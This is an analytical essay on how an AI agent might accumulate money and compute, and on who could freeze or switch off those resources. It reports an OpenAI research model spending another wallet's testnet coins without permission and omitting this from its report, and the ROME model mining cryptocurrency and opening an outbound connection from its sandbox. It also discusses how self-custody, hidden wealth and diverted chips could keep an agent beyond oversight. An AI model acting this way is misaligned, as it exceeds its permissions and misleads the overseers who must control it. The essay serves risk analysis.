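Under these rules, an agent with 1 percent of the wealth would lose it all if the holders of the other 99 percent united against it. But the strongest party doesn't always take everything. Suppose that A has half of all wealth while B and C have a quarter each. A could overpower B if C stayed out, but C would be next, so C sides with B and together they match A. C also won't help A rob B, because any gain would give A more than half of the wealth, and A could then rob C. The division is therefore stable, even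 though A is twice as rich as either of the others. If A started with 51 percent, it could take everything.

The next example, which follows Jordan's rules, is less reassuring. Two rivals each have 49.5 percent of the resources, and an AI agent has 1 percent. Neither rival can overpower the other alone, but either could with the agent's help. An ally that ended up with more than half could then overpower its partner, so the only division both can trust is half each. The agent could go from 1 percent to 50 percent, while its ally would gain only half a percentage point.

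The figures are not a literal guide to real conflicts, since real thieves face courts, police and the cost of the theft, and Jordan also considered versions in which a group's power depends on its size as well as its wealth. But the example shows that a small holding can matter a great deal when larger parties are evenly matched and hostile to each other. It is also a reason to be careful with Carlsmith's hope that several strong AI systems would restrain one another, because whether they would do so depends on who each system expects to be robbed next.

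### The record of wars and disputes

Most of the evidence on how much resources decide outcomes comes from countries. Michael Beckley, in *The Power of Nations* (2018), finds that the side with fewer resources prevailed in roughly 20 to 30 percent of international disputes and wars. The richer side therefore won 70 to 80 percent of the time, which is well above chance.

The American Interest's *What Is Power* (2009) cites Ivan Arreguín-Toft's study of 196 wars over two centuries, in which the side with more military strength and population won 71 percent of the time. But when the weaker side used a different kind of strategy from its opponent, usually guerrilla war against a conventional army, it won almost 64 percent of the time. Some of this may reflect which countries chose guerrilla war, since a weak side with a friendly population and good hiding places has more reason to try it. Even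 so, the figure casts doubt on the idea that the side with more resources can win by copying the weaker side's strategy, because an occupying army can't easily become a guerrilla force in somebody else's country.

The results also depend on what counts as a resource. Beckley argues that gross measures such as population and GDP mislead because they ignore what a country must spend to keep itself going. He recommends *net resources*, assets minus liabilities, and finds that they predict outcomes better. Since governments don't publish such a balance, he uses GDP multiplied by GDP per head as a rough substitute. A country of a billion people who produce $1,000 each has twice the GDP of a country of 50 million people who produce $10,000 each. On Beckley's measure, the smaller country scores five times higher, because the larger one uses most of its output to feed and govern its population.

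The same correction would apply to an AI agent. One that earns $10 million a month and spends $9.9 million of it on compute has only $100,000 a month left for anything else. A smaller agent with lower running costs might have more to spend on getting what it wants.

In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) find that the *capability ratio*, the usual measure of two countries' relative strength, predicts the outcomes of militarised disputes barely better than random guessing. The ratio compares the countries on an index built from figures such as population, energy use, steel production and military spending. This finding needn't contradict Beckley, because many such disputes end without a winner, and a measure may predict fairly well which side is likelier to win but poorly whether either side will win.

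They then used machine learning to build a new score from the same data, and it predicted outcomes about ten times better. The standard ratio had evidently lost useful information by combining the original figures badly. A total may be just as poor a summary of an AI agent's holdings. Someone trying to predict what an agent could do with $10 million in cash and a thousand rented chips would want to know each figure separately, and probably much more.

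Carroll and Kenkel also used their score to repeat an earlier study of when conflict begins. They found that conflict is always most likely when the state that benefits least from the existing arrangement has most of the power. Resources may therefore affect whether a contest happens as well as who wins it.

### From states to AI agents

The wars are very weak evidence about how an AI agent with 1 percent of the world's resources would fare against a united 99 percent, because the same rate of upsets is compatible with very different chances for the agent. When two parties' resources are in the ratio r, the richer side's odds of winning are r^m. If the richer side wins three times out of four, its odds are 3 to 1, but m then depends on how unequal the typical pair is. If the richer side typically has twice as much, m is about 1.6, and the agent's chance is about 0.07 percent. If the richer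 side typically has ten times as much, m is about 0.5, and the agent's chance is about 10 percent.

The wars and disputes on record are also a selected group. A government that is sure to lose will often concede before a dispute begins, and its concession never appears in the data as a victory for the stronger side. Counting only open disputes may therefore understate the effect of resources.

The larger difficulty is that states hold their resources more securely than many AI agents do. A state has territory, an army and a population that mostly lives where it can collect taxes. An enemy can cut off its trade or freeze its foreign accounts, but can't shut down its army in the same way. Many of an AI agent's holdings are claims that others can withdraw. If Iceland had kept its fishing fleet in British harbours and paid the crews from a British bank, it would have found it harder to resist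 British pressure in the 1950s. For agents with such holdings, the record of states probably exaggerates how much power a small share of resources brings.

Comparisons with conflicts between states may also understate how much control AI agents could gain with few resources. AI agents might be able to copy their best strategist a thousand times, move to another continent in an afternoon or conceal that they exist, none of which a country can do. States have also never faced an opponent that thinks much faster than they do, so nobody has data on how often such an opponent would win with 1 percent of the resources.

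### Growing instead of fighting

A party can also increase its share by growing faster than everyone else, without winning any contest. Tom Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines whether the country that leads in AI could dominate the world economy this way.

Ordinary exponential growth wouldn't be enough. If two economies both double every 30 years, the larger one stays the same number of times larger. Davidson argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially any work people can do, would change this. An economy could then spend its output on making more workers, in the form of chips and robots, and these would produce more output to spend on still more workers. Growth would speed up as the economy grew. He represents this with

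Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output and k is a constant. The larger an economy is, the faster it grows.

Suppose one economy starts at 60 and another at 40. When the first has grown tenfold, to 600, the second has reached only 100, and the leader's share has risen from 60 to 86 percent. But the equation puts a small economy at a large disadvantage. If an AI agent had a separate economy of 1 and everybody else had 99, by the time the larger economy had grown tenfold, the agent's would have grown by less than 1 percent, and its share would have fallen from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent. To avoid this, the agent would have to trade with the larger economy or find a much faster way to grow.

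Trade also makes it harder for a single country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade with each other and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc would need more than half of world output to succeed. He thinks the United States could plausibly reach that share if it led in AI, since Britain's share of world output grew about eightfold during the industrial revolution.

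No country makes everything it needs, though. Cutting off trade might reduce every country's output to a third for a while, as countries rebuilt whole industries such as chip-making equipment. Davidson thinks a leading country might accept this, because an economy that doubles every year or faster would soon recover. Threatening to stop trading might even be enough to get it favourable terms.

Davidson takes imitation more seriously. Copying a technology is easier than discovering it, which is how Japan and later China grew so quickly. American companies would also compete to sell AI services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, and much of the new machinery would then be built and used there. He tentatively thinks the leading country could outgrow the rest only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading, and he is unsure whether it would.

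Another of his objections resembles the reasoning in Jordan's games. If 51 of 100 equal people can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson doubts this would restrain a single country, because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away.

He considers it less likely that one company could outgrow the world, but still "strikingly plausible". An AI agent that accumulated resources would be more like the company than the country, because it would start inside an economy that others govern.

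### A model of runaway leads

In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Tobias Sytsma of RAND studies when an early lead in AGI fades and when it compounds. He defines a *decisive economic advantage* as one where economic feedback keeps widening the gap, so that the follower can't restore the balance through its own policies soon enough to matter.

Sytsma models two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in technology, in how widely they use AI, and in hardware. He assumes that AI can fully replace human labour. In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful and the leader's head start has ended. If x is the technology gap and z is the gap in use, both on a logarithmic scale, they change at the rates

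dx/dt = ax + βz and dz/dt = ρx + bz.

Negative values of a and b mean that each gap would shrink by itself, for instance because the follower imitates the leader. β measures how much the leader learns from using AI widely, and ρ measures how much use grows as technology improves. Even when both gaps tend to shrink, the lead grows if βρ is greater than ab. If a and b are both −0.2, ab is 0.04, so the lead grows when β and ρ are both 0.9 (βρ = 0.81) and fades when they are both 0.1 (βρ = 0.01).

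When hardware is scarce, another loop can take over. The leader's higher income pays for more chips and data centres. These allow wider use of AI, which improves the technology and raises income again. Of the model's three loops, this one is closest to plain accumulation. The third is an intelligence explosion, where a is positive because better AI directly speeds up the development of better AI.

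Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The gap eventually closed in about 20 percent of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. This proportion varied from 39 to 62 percent depending on how quickly investment responded and whether the head start lasted three months or two years. A leader that far ahead could spend ten times the follower's entire income on hardware by using 10 percent of its own.

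These proportions depend heavily on the range for a and are not real-world probabilities. Sytsma drew a evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five of every eight runs had a positive a, which produces an intelligence explosion. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive a. The gap therefore appeared in roughly 78 percent of the runs with an intelligence explosion but only 5 or 6 percent of those without one. In this model, accumulation alone can produce extreme dominance, but it seldom does so within 20 years.

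A hundredfold gap is also much easier to prevent without an intelligence explosion. Sytsma tested what happens if the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and slows the leader's research once the leader's income is five times its own. A medium-strength version of this response prevented the gap in 67.5 percent of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6.2 percent of cases with one. Acting earlier generally worked better.

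Neither Davidson nor Sytsma argues that a large share of resources leads to control over outcomes. Davidson sets aside the possibility that other countries would use military force to stop one from pulling ahead. Sytsma leaves out alliances and most political responses, and calls it an open question whether economic dominance becomes political or military dominance. He also assumes that people can deploy AGI reliably and keep control of it, so neither bloc in his model faces an AI agent with its own aims.

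Such an agent would have to double a holding of $1 million about 20 times to reach $1 trillion, or around 1 percent of the world's annual output. This would take less than two years if the holding doubled every month, and about two centuries if it grew 7 percent a year. Slower growth would give people more time to react, unless the agent hid its wealth.

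## Money: what an AI agent can hold and who can freeze it

An agent that needs years to turn $1 million into something much larger has to hold the money in some form while it does so. That form largely determines who can take the money away, how quickly they can do it, and what they lose by doing it.

The weakest claim an AI agent can have on money is a person's promise to spend it as the agent asks. *Making deals with AIs*, a write-up on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment in which researchers awarded AI models a bounty for reports of misaligned behaviour. They split it equally among six reports, one from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and five from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.0 Flash asked for computing time to test itself for bias, which the researchers provided, and Gemini 2.5 Pro asked for donations to alignment research. The models never held any money and could have done nothing if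 the researchers had changed their minds.

### Balances on platforms and in banks

A balance on a platform, such as a freelance marketplace or a cryptocurrency exchange, is slightly better. When an agent finishes a job, the customer pays the platform, which credits the agent's account, and the agent later asks for a payout. The platform can close the account before the job, hold the payment for review or refuse the payout, usually without going to court. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists identity checks, CAPTCHA puzzles and bans on automated accounts among the obstacles to an agent earning its own living. An agent that does good work can therefore lose its balance just because the platform finds out that it isn't human. The platform loses only its commission on that one seller.

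A platform can also stop paying out for reasons unrelated to the agent. On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Customers' balances were unchanged on paper, but Binance suspended all deposits and withdrawals while promising to cover the losses, according to Khaleej Times' *Crypto exchange Binance freezes assets after $6.3 billion security breach* (2026), which puts the number of registered users at 335 million. Eight days later, Binance was still working to reopen withdrawals of several coins, according to The Block's *Elliptic says Binance hackers swapped stolen tokens for $124M in bitcoin* (2026).

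An agent normally reaches a bank account through a person or company that opened it. (Whether an AI system could own an account is a question about legal ownership.) The agent logs in or presents a card number, the bank approves the payment, a payment network carries it and the recipient's bank credits the money. Four parties can stop this:

1. The account holder can change the password or cancel the card, which takes minutes.
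2. The bank can decline the payment, or freeze the account if the activity looks suspicious.
3. The payment network or the recipient's bank can reject the transfer.
4. A court or government can order any of the banks to freeze the money.

Money in a bank is safer than a platform balance in most other respects. Banks have legal duties to their customers, and in the United States deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor if a bank fails. But these protections belong to the person or company named on the account. A bank that closes the account normally returns the balance to that account holder, so an agent in conflict with the account holder would get nothing.

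### Stablecoins

A *stablecoin* is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar. The two largest are Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC. Their balances are entries on a *blockchain*, a public ledger that many computers maintain. An agent can hold stablecoins without opening an account with anyone. It needs only a *wallet*, software that stores a secret key and uses it to sign payments.

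When the agent pays, its wallet signs an instruction with the key and sends it to the network. The network's computers check the signature and run the issuer's program, which moves the balance from one address to another. The program first checks a list of blocked addresses that the issuer controls. If the agent's address is on the list, the transfer fails even though the signature is valid. The issuer can therefore freeze the agent's money without finding the key, the agent or the machine it runs on.

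The U.S. *GENIUS Act* (2025) will require stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze their coins. Once it takes effect, by January 2027 at the latest, a licensed company may issue stablecoins only if it has the technology to carry out any "lawful order" and will do so. A lawful order is a final order from a court or authorised federal agency that requires the issuer to seize, freeze, destroy or block the transfer of its coins. It must identify the coins or accounts with reasonable precision and be open to review or appeal. Issuers must also be able to block transactions that break federal or state law. Exchanges may not offer a foreign company's stablecoin in the United States unless that company can and will obey lawful orders too.

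The Act exempts transactions through an individual's own wallet only from its section on who may issue and sell stablecoins. The duty to obey freezing orders is in a different section, so the issuer can freeze coins even if the holder keeps their own key.

The Binance theft shows how quickly issuers can act. A Secret Service official said investigators identified and froze stolen funds within minutes, according to a Justice Department statement reprinted in Texas Border Business' *U.S. Seeks to Recover Over $1B Stolen by North Korea*. Tether froze about $1.57 billion and Circle more than $800 million. IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* cites an estimate from the tracing firm TRM Labs that stablecoin issuers froze $2.67 billion in total, about 42 percent of what the thieves took.

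A freeze can lead to the money's value being transferred to someone else. Coin Insider's *DOJ Seeks $1.1B USDC Forfeiture Linked to Binance Hack* reports that the US government asked a court on 23 November to order the forfeiture of $1.1 billion in USDC. Circle had blocked the coins, which were held at 36 addresses on 18 blockchains, but told investigators that it had no technical means of moving them. It agreed instead to create the same amount of new USDC for the government if the court approved, which would leave the thieves with useless coins.

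An issuer loses little by freezing coins. It keeps the reserves behind them, and it would lose more by angering a government than by losing one customer. Freezes can also affect innocent people. Daodu (2026) points out in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* that some of the wallets that issuers targeted did not belong to hackers, and that anyone who receives tainted coins could face a freeze. An agent that sells its services to strangers would face this risk constantly, since it can't easily tell where a customer's money came from.

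But an issuer has to identify the right addresses and block them before the coins move on. EconoTimes' *Senate Democratic Staff Cite More Than $34.6 Million in USDT Outflows* (2026) describes a much slower freeze. Israel published a seizure notice in June 2023, but Tether did not freeze 34 of the 39 addresses until March 2024. By the Senate staff's account, more than $34.6 million in USDT left the wallets after the notice. Tether's chief executive, Paolo Ardoino, defended the company's broader record. An agent that nobody suspected would have at least as much time to exchange its stablecoins for an asset that has no issuer.

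### Coins in self-custody

Bitcoin is the obvious choice for an agent trying to hold money that no company can freeze, because no company issues it or keeps a list of blocked addresses. The agent can hold it in *self-custody*, which means keeping the secret key itself so that no company can move the funds. To pay, the agent signs an instruction and sends it to the network, where one of the many computers competing to extend the ledger includes it. Any of them can ignore the payment, but the next one may accept it, so a large majority would have to refuse it together to stop it permanently.

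TRM Labs estimated that after the stablecoin issuers had finished freezing funds, the Binance thieves still had 18,270 bitcoin and more than 420,000 ether, the main coin of the Ethereum blockchain. These were worth about $2.4 billion. However, IBTimes UK reports that a security council did freeze 8,426 ether on Arbitrum, a separate network built on top of Ethereum. That ether was worth about $18 million at the day's low of $2,178 per coin. An agent therefore has to consider both which coin it holds and which network it holds it on.

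Self-custody doesn't rule out seizure either. In October 2025, the US government announced that it had taken 127,271 bitcoin, worth more than $14 billion, from wallets that the businessman Chen Zhi controlled himself (Blockworks, *DOJ seeks forfeiture of more than $14B in bitcoin*). Nobody can move bitcoin without a valid signature, so somebody on the government's side must have had access to the keys. An AI agent may be more exposed to this than a person, who can memorise a key or hide a written copy. The agent has to keep its key in a computer's memory, where whoever runs the computer may be able to copy it, or ask another system to sign.

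Self-custody also doesn't keep a coin's value stable. After the Binance theft, the price of bitcoin fell to $76,368. At that price, Chen's coins would have been worth about $9.7 billion, almost a third less than when the government announced the seizure. An agent with its savings in bitcoin and its bills in dollars could run out of money even if no one took or froze its coins.

The thieves' main difficulty was turning the coins into things they wanted. According to figures from the analysis firm Elliptic, reported by The Block, they had used more than 20,000 wallets and 65,000 transactions on 16 blockchains by 6 November to hide where the coins came from. Elliptic estimated that they had still probably cashed out only a "negligible amount". It attributes the theft to North Korea, which has years of practice, and expected the thieves to turn to private brokers and Chinese money-laundering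 networks next. Elliptic saw no evidence of an AI agent making decisions, though hiding money through thousands of small transactions is repetitive work that an agent could do cheaply.

The low figure may rise. Elliptic put the amount still in wallets linked to the theft at $3.11 billion on 6 November. Later that month its estimate was about $2.35 billion, according to Gulf News' *US moves to recover $1.1 billion stolen in Binance hack*. Falling prices, later freezes or a change in what Elliptic counted could explain some of the drop, but the thieves may also have moved some of the money out. A holder who can wait months has more options than the first week suggests.

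### Russia's frozen reserves

Governments face the same choice between claims and assets they hold themselves. Within four days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies froze the Russian central bank's reserves in their countries. Russia's finance minister, Anton Siluanov, said the freeze covered about $300 billion of the bank's roughly $640 billion in reserves. The frozen money was mostly deposits and bonds, and Russia lost the use of it as soon as the institutions that held the records stopped taking its instructions.

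Russia also had about 2,300 tonnes of gold, then worth around $130 billion, in vaults at home. No foreign government could freeze it, but several could make it harder to sell. In March 2022, the US Treasury warned that its sanctions covered gold transactions with Russia's central bank. In June, Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States banned new imports of Russian gold. Russia could still sell to buyers in countries that had not joined the sanctions. When gold passed $4,000 an ounce in October 2025, 2,300 tonnes was worth nearly $300 billion, about as much as the frozen reserves.

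The freeze blocked Russia's access to almost half of its reserves but did not stop the war. Russia had its own soldiers, weapons factories and oil, and it kept earning money from exports. European countries kept buying Russian gas for months after they froze the reserves, because stopping the gas would have hurt them much more than freezing the reserves did. Russia's leverage came from producing things other countries needed, and very little of it came from its bank balances.

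An AI agent with bitcoin in self-custody is in a similar position to Russia with its gold, except that the agent has no army or gas. The comparison partly supports the fear of AI agents accumulating resources, because a determined holder can keep some wealth beyond the reach of the world's richest governments. It also suggests that such wealth is most useful to someone who already has other means of getting things done.

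### How agents pay, and who can still refuse

Most payment systems assume that a person is present to type in a card number or approve a charge. In 2025, the American exchange Coinbase introduced *x402*, a protocol that lets software pay for a web service without opening an account with the seller. Its name comes from 402, a code that the web's designers reserved long ago to mean "payment required". A typical payment goes as follows:

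1. The agent requests something from a seller's server, such as a page of data or an answer from an AI model.
2. The server replies with code 402, a price, the coins it accepts and an address.
3. The agent's wallet signs a payment for that amount, and the agent repeats its request with the signature attached.
4. The seller, or an intermediary working for it, checks the signature and submits the payment to a blockchain.
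5. The server sends what the agent asked for.

People usually decide what an agent can spend, even though nobody has to approve each purchase. Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets agents pay with USDC. Its *Fund the wallet and grant agent permissions* explains that every payment fails until a user has put money in the wallet and given the agent permission to sign. Coinbase's wallets for agents let the owner limit spending. They also keep the key in Coinbase's secured hardware, so the agent can't pay if Coinbase stops signing.

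Other arrangements give the agent more freedom. Venice, a company that sells access to AI models, publishes a guide to building an agent that pays for its own model calls through x402. The agent in the sample program enforces a $5 budget on itself, so the limit holds only if the program works and the agent doesn't alter it. The wallet's balance is a firmer limit, but it rises whenever somebody pays the agent.

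If an agent keeps bitcoin in self-custody, no bank or issuer can freeze it, but a seller can still refuse the coin, refuse the agent as a customer, or take the payment and deliver nothing. Nobody can reverse a bitcoin payment, whereas a bank can often reverse a card payment when a seller cheats. The coin's history is also public on the blockchain, so a seller worried about stolen money can check it and decline.

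The earlier example of an agent that needs machines for a year gives a rough estimate of the trade-off. Five parties each had a 95 percent chance of doing their part, so the agent had a 77 percent chance of a full year if none of them could be replaced. Self-custody removes the holder of the money and the payment firm, and the chance that the other three all do their part is 0.95^3, or about 86 percent. But the machine owner must now be willing to accept the coin. If the probability of that is a, the chance of a full year is 0.86 × a, which exceeds 77 percent only when a is above about 90 percent. Self-custody could easily lower the chance of a full year for an agent with nothing to hide.

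If a government orders every bank to stop serving the agent, its bank balance buys nothing, but it can still spend bitcoin with anyone willing to sell to it. The number of willing sellers would depend on how alarmed people were and on whether governments punished those who sold to it. Qu and colleagues note that some sellers of model calls and cloud computing already take cryptocurrency. They also stress that an agent with plenty of capital can remain tied to one host or to an account that requires a verified identity, and that shutting down its only running copy can disable it however much money it has.

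### What agents have earned

For an agent to build up money of its own, it has to earn more than it spends. Qu and colleagues write this as

E[R] ≥ C,

where E[R] is the revenue that the agent can expect over some period and C is what it costs to run. C includes model calls, tools, rented computing, transaction fees and the waste from failed attempts.

The best evidence on whether agents can do paid work comes from the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025). It gives agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index was introduced. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21 percent.

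This improvement could turn a loss into a profit. In an illustration by Qu and colleagues, an agent earns $5 for a job such as designing a poster and pays $0.75 in running costs. If it pays the costs on every attempt but earns the $5 only when the work is good enough, it breaks even at a 15 percent success rate. At 2.5 percent it loses more than 60 cents per attempt, and at 41.3 percent it makes about $1.32. Real projects are usually larger and cost more to attempt, and the index leaves out finding clients, passing identity checks and getting paid. Still, doing the work is no longer the clear obstacle it was a year earlier.

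Actual recorded earnings are much smaller. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that wrote and published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents per post. The money came through a platform, and platform earnings are the easiest kind for others to withhold. Even with no costs, an agent earning $200 a week would need about 96 years to reach $1 million. A hundred copies could do it in about a year, but only if readers and advertisers wanted 200,000 such posts a week.

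Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tested a whole business instead of separate jobs. For about a month, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, choosing products, setting prices and answering customers, while Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800, mainly because the agent bought metal cubes and sold them at a loss. For a while it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Anthropic reported that a second phase, with newer models and better tools, largely ended the loss-making weeks. In both phases, people owned the business and could have stopped it at any time.

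In February 2026, the developer Sigil Wen announced Automaton, an AI system that, by Wen's account, pays for its own existence, improves itself and copies itself without human intervention. It gives each agent a wallet to pay for computing through Wen's project Conway. If the balance runs out, the agent stops. Wen argues that agents are now limited more by a lack of permission than by a lack of intelligence, because the internet is designed for human users.

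Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected that increasing the distance between people and what AI systems do is bad for the world. He thought Ethereum should make people freer, not free something else while people's own situation stays the same or gets worse. He also doubted that the agents were as sovereign as Wen suggested, since they rely on models from centralised companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402*, which reports the exchange, gives no figures for the agents' earnings.

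Buterin's doubt is justified where money is concerned. An Automaton holds USDC, which Circle can freeze. It buys access to models through Conway, which can refuse the transaction, and the models' developers can also cut off access. Its own key protects it from very few of the people who might want to stop it. But an Automaton does not need a person to keep paying for it, so one that covered its costs could keep running after its owner lost interest. Someone would then have to decide to stop it, because it would no longer shut down when a person forgot to renew a subscription.

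### Money that an agent took

An agent can also take money. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal research model to update a prototype for trading cryptocurrency and get it running on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum whose coins have no market value. Running programs there still costs a fee in those coins. *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* (Dent, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model neither a funded wallet nor permission to spend from one. After failing to get free coins from developer services, the model paid the fees from somebody else's wallet.

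The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the incident, which draws on the model's reasoning log. The model considered whether it was allowed to use the coins and decided that this was acceptable, partly because they had no real-world value. It then reported that it had finished the task but didn't mention the unauthorised spending. OpenAI is concerned that a model can decide for itself that an action is harmless and take it without the owner's consent. The company says it has since added safeguards that keep models off the live internet in similar tests.

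This is weak evidence that agents will steal money that has real value. The model needed a few coins for one task and did not try to build up a reserve, and it might have decided differently if the coins had been worth something. But the network would have processed valuable coins the same way, because it checks only whether a signature is valid, not who made it or whether they had permission.

OpenAI discovered the spending on 25 September, 91 days after it happened, during an audit of earlier runs (Grigera Naón, 2026, *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*). Investigators froze some of the money from Binance within minutes because a company was watching its accounts and billions of dollars had disappeared from them. A small theft from a wallet that nobody checks might go unnoticed until the money is gone, even if an issuer could have frozen it on the first day.

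## Compute: rented, diverted and owned machines

Compute matters more to an AI agent than money does, because an agent with no money can keep running as long as someone else pays for its machines, but no amount of money keeps it running without machines.

Most agents run on a language model, which produces text in small pieces called *tokens*, and each token takes some processing. Suppose a group of machines produces 10,000 tokens a second, or 864 million a day. If a typical task takes 1 million tokens, the agent can finish 864 tasks a day. If it reasons ten times as long about each task, it can finish only 86. With ten times the machines, it could reason that long and still finish all 864.

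Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues argue in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) that run-time compute is becoming more important because more of what models can do now comes from long reasoning during use. A thief who copies a model but has few chips would get much less out of it than its developer does. Extra compute helps least when the agent is waiting for something else, such as a bank transfer or a customer's reply.

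### What a million dollars rents

The leading AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), most of them designed by Nvidia. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rental price of one B200, a recent Nvidia chip, at $9.52 an hour on 28 November. A year has 8,760 hours, so the number of chips that $1 million keeps running for a year is

$1,000,000 / ($9.52 × 8,760) ≈ 12.

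At that date's price of $10.85 an hour, the same money would run between ten and eleven of the newer B300s. It would run about 42 of the older H100s, which customers were renting for about $2.74 an hour in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

These prices have risen steeply. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing B200 rents up 120 percent since January. An agent that saved its dollars over that period instead of renting at once could then rent less than half as much computing with them.

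Frontier AI companies have far more compute. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2025 that the company would have well over a million GPUs running by the end of that year. A million GPUs is about 83,000 times as many as twelve. Asianet Newsable also reports that Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now has an AI business, secured $40 billion in debt to buy GPUs and expand its data centres. At the November price, $40 billion would rent about 480,000 B200s for a year.

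Twelve chips are enough to run a very large model. A server with eight B200s has about 1.4 terabytes of memory, and a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about 1 terabyte if each parameter needs one byte. A single server can therefore hold the model and answer many requests at once. A million dollars is far less than it costs to train a frontier model, but it can pay for a capable agent to work on many tasks in parallel all year.

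### Who can switch the machines off

An agent can rent machines, divert them (use them without the owner's permission), or run on machines owned by the agent itself or by a cooperating person or company.

| How the agent has the machines | Who can switch them off | How fast | What the agent needs to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting | The cloud company or the account holder | Minutes | A copy of itself elsewhere, and another company that will take its money |
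| Diverting | The machines' owner | Seconds, once the owner notices | Other machines it can get into, or a copy nobody has found |
| Owning | Anyone with access to the site, or the electricity supplier | Minutes from inside the building; longer from outside if there is backup power | Another site with power and cooling, and its chips or new ones |

A cloud company has little commercial reason to look closely at a customer that pays on time. If it ends the service, it can delete the machines and everything stored on them, so an agent with no copy elsewhere loses its work as well as its compute. Many agents are more vulnerable because they don't hold a copy of their own model. They send each request to a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which can refuse it even if the agent's rented machines are still running.

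Diverted machines cost the agent nothing, but the more it takes, the more likely the owner is to notice. Suppose a company has 100 chips. If an agent uses one of them and has a 1 percent chance of discovery each day, it lasts 100 days on average and gets 100 chip-days. If it uses 20 and has a 40 percent chance of discovery each day, it lasts two and a half days on average and gets 50 chip-days, half as much.

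Owning machines protects an agent from a cloud company that changes its mind about renting to it. Chips in current use generally keep working without any permission from their maker, so an owner has something closer to direct control than a renter does. But the machines need a building, power and people to replace failed parts. Twelve B200s and the servers around them draw roughly 20 kilowatts, about as much as 17 average American homes. Owned machines are also harder to move. A renter dropped by one cloud company can start again elsewhere within the hour if another company accepts it, while an owner has to physically transport the servers. This makes an owner more vulnerable to someone who knows where the machines are.

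### A model that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on the agent model ROME, documents a case of a model diverting compute during training. A team linked to Alibaba trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. ROME could run commands in a *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from everything else.

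Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from a team's training servers. Some were attempts to reach the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its own logs, it found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the model was calling tools and running code.

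The model used some of the team's GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. In another instance, it opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. This type of connection can let someone outside bypass a firewall's limits on incoming traffic. Neither action was requested in the model's tasks or needed to complete them.

*Let It Flow* reports that the mining took computing time away from training, raised the company's bills and exposed it to legal and reputational risk. It gives no figure for the coins mined. They were probably worth much less than the computing time, because GPU mining has paid poorly since Ethereum stopped rewarding it in 2022. The mining also doesn't seem to have given the model any more computing power to run on, because in the team's set-up the sandbox passed the model's requests to separate machines that produced its tokens.

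The team calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training a model to use tools. Neither the mining nor the outside connection helped with the tasks, and the team does not report that the model had any plan for the coins, so the case does not clearly show instrumental convergence. The model may just have tried many commands, including some from the code in its training data. The case is good evidence that a model can divert compute without instructions, but much weaker evidence that it had a goal of accumulating anything.

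The mining was also discovered partly because mining software has to communicate with other computers, and the firewall identified this traffic as mining. Nobody had installed the firewall specifically to watch the model. An agent that used spare chips for its own reasoning would not need to send that kind of traffic.

### Easy to find in bulk, hard to find in pieces

Large amounts of compute are hard to hide. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay on a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, points out that only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories can make them. Most existing chips sit in giant data centres, some of which use as much electricity as a power plant generates, and most of the others can be traced through the sellers' customer records. The forum post *there may be powerful ai safety levers in the energy sector* adds that these data centres need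 land, cooling, transformers and several layers of permits. Their owners can't move them abroad the way they could move money or a copy of a model.

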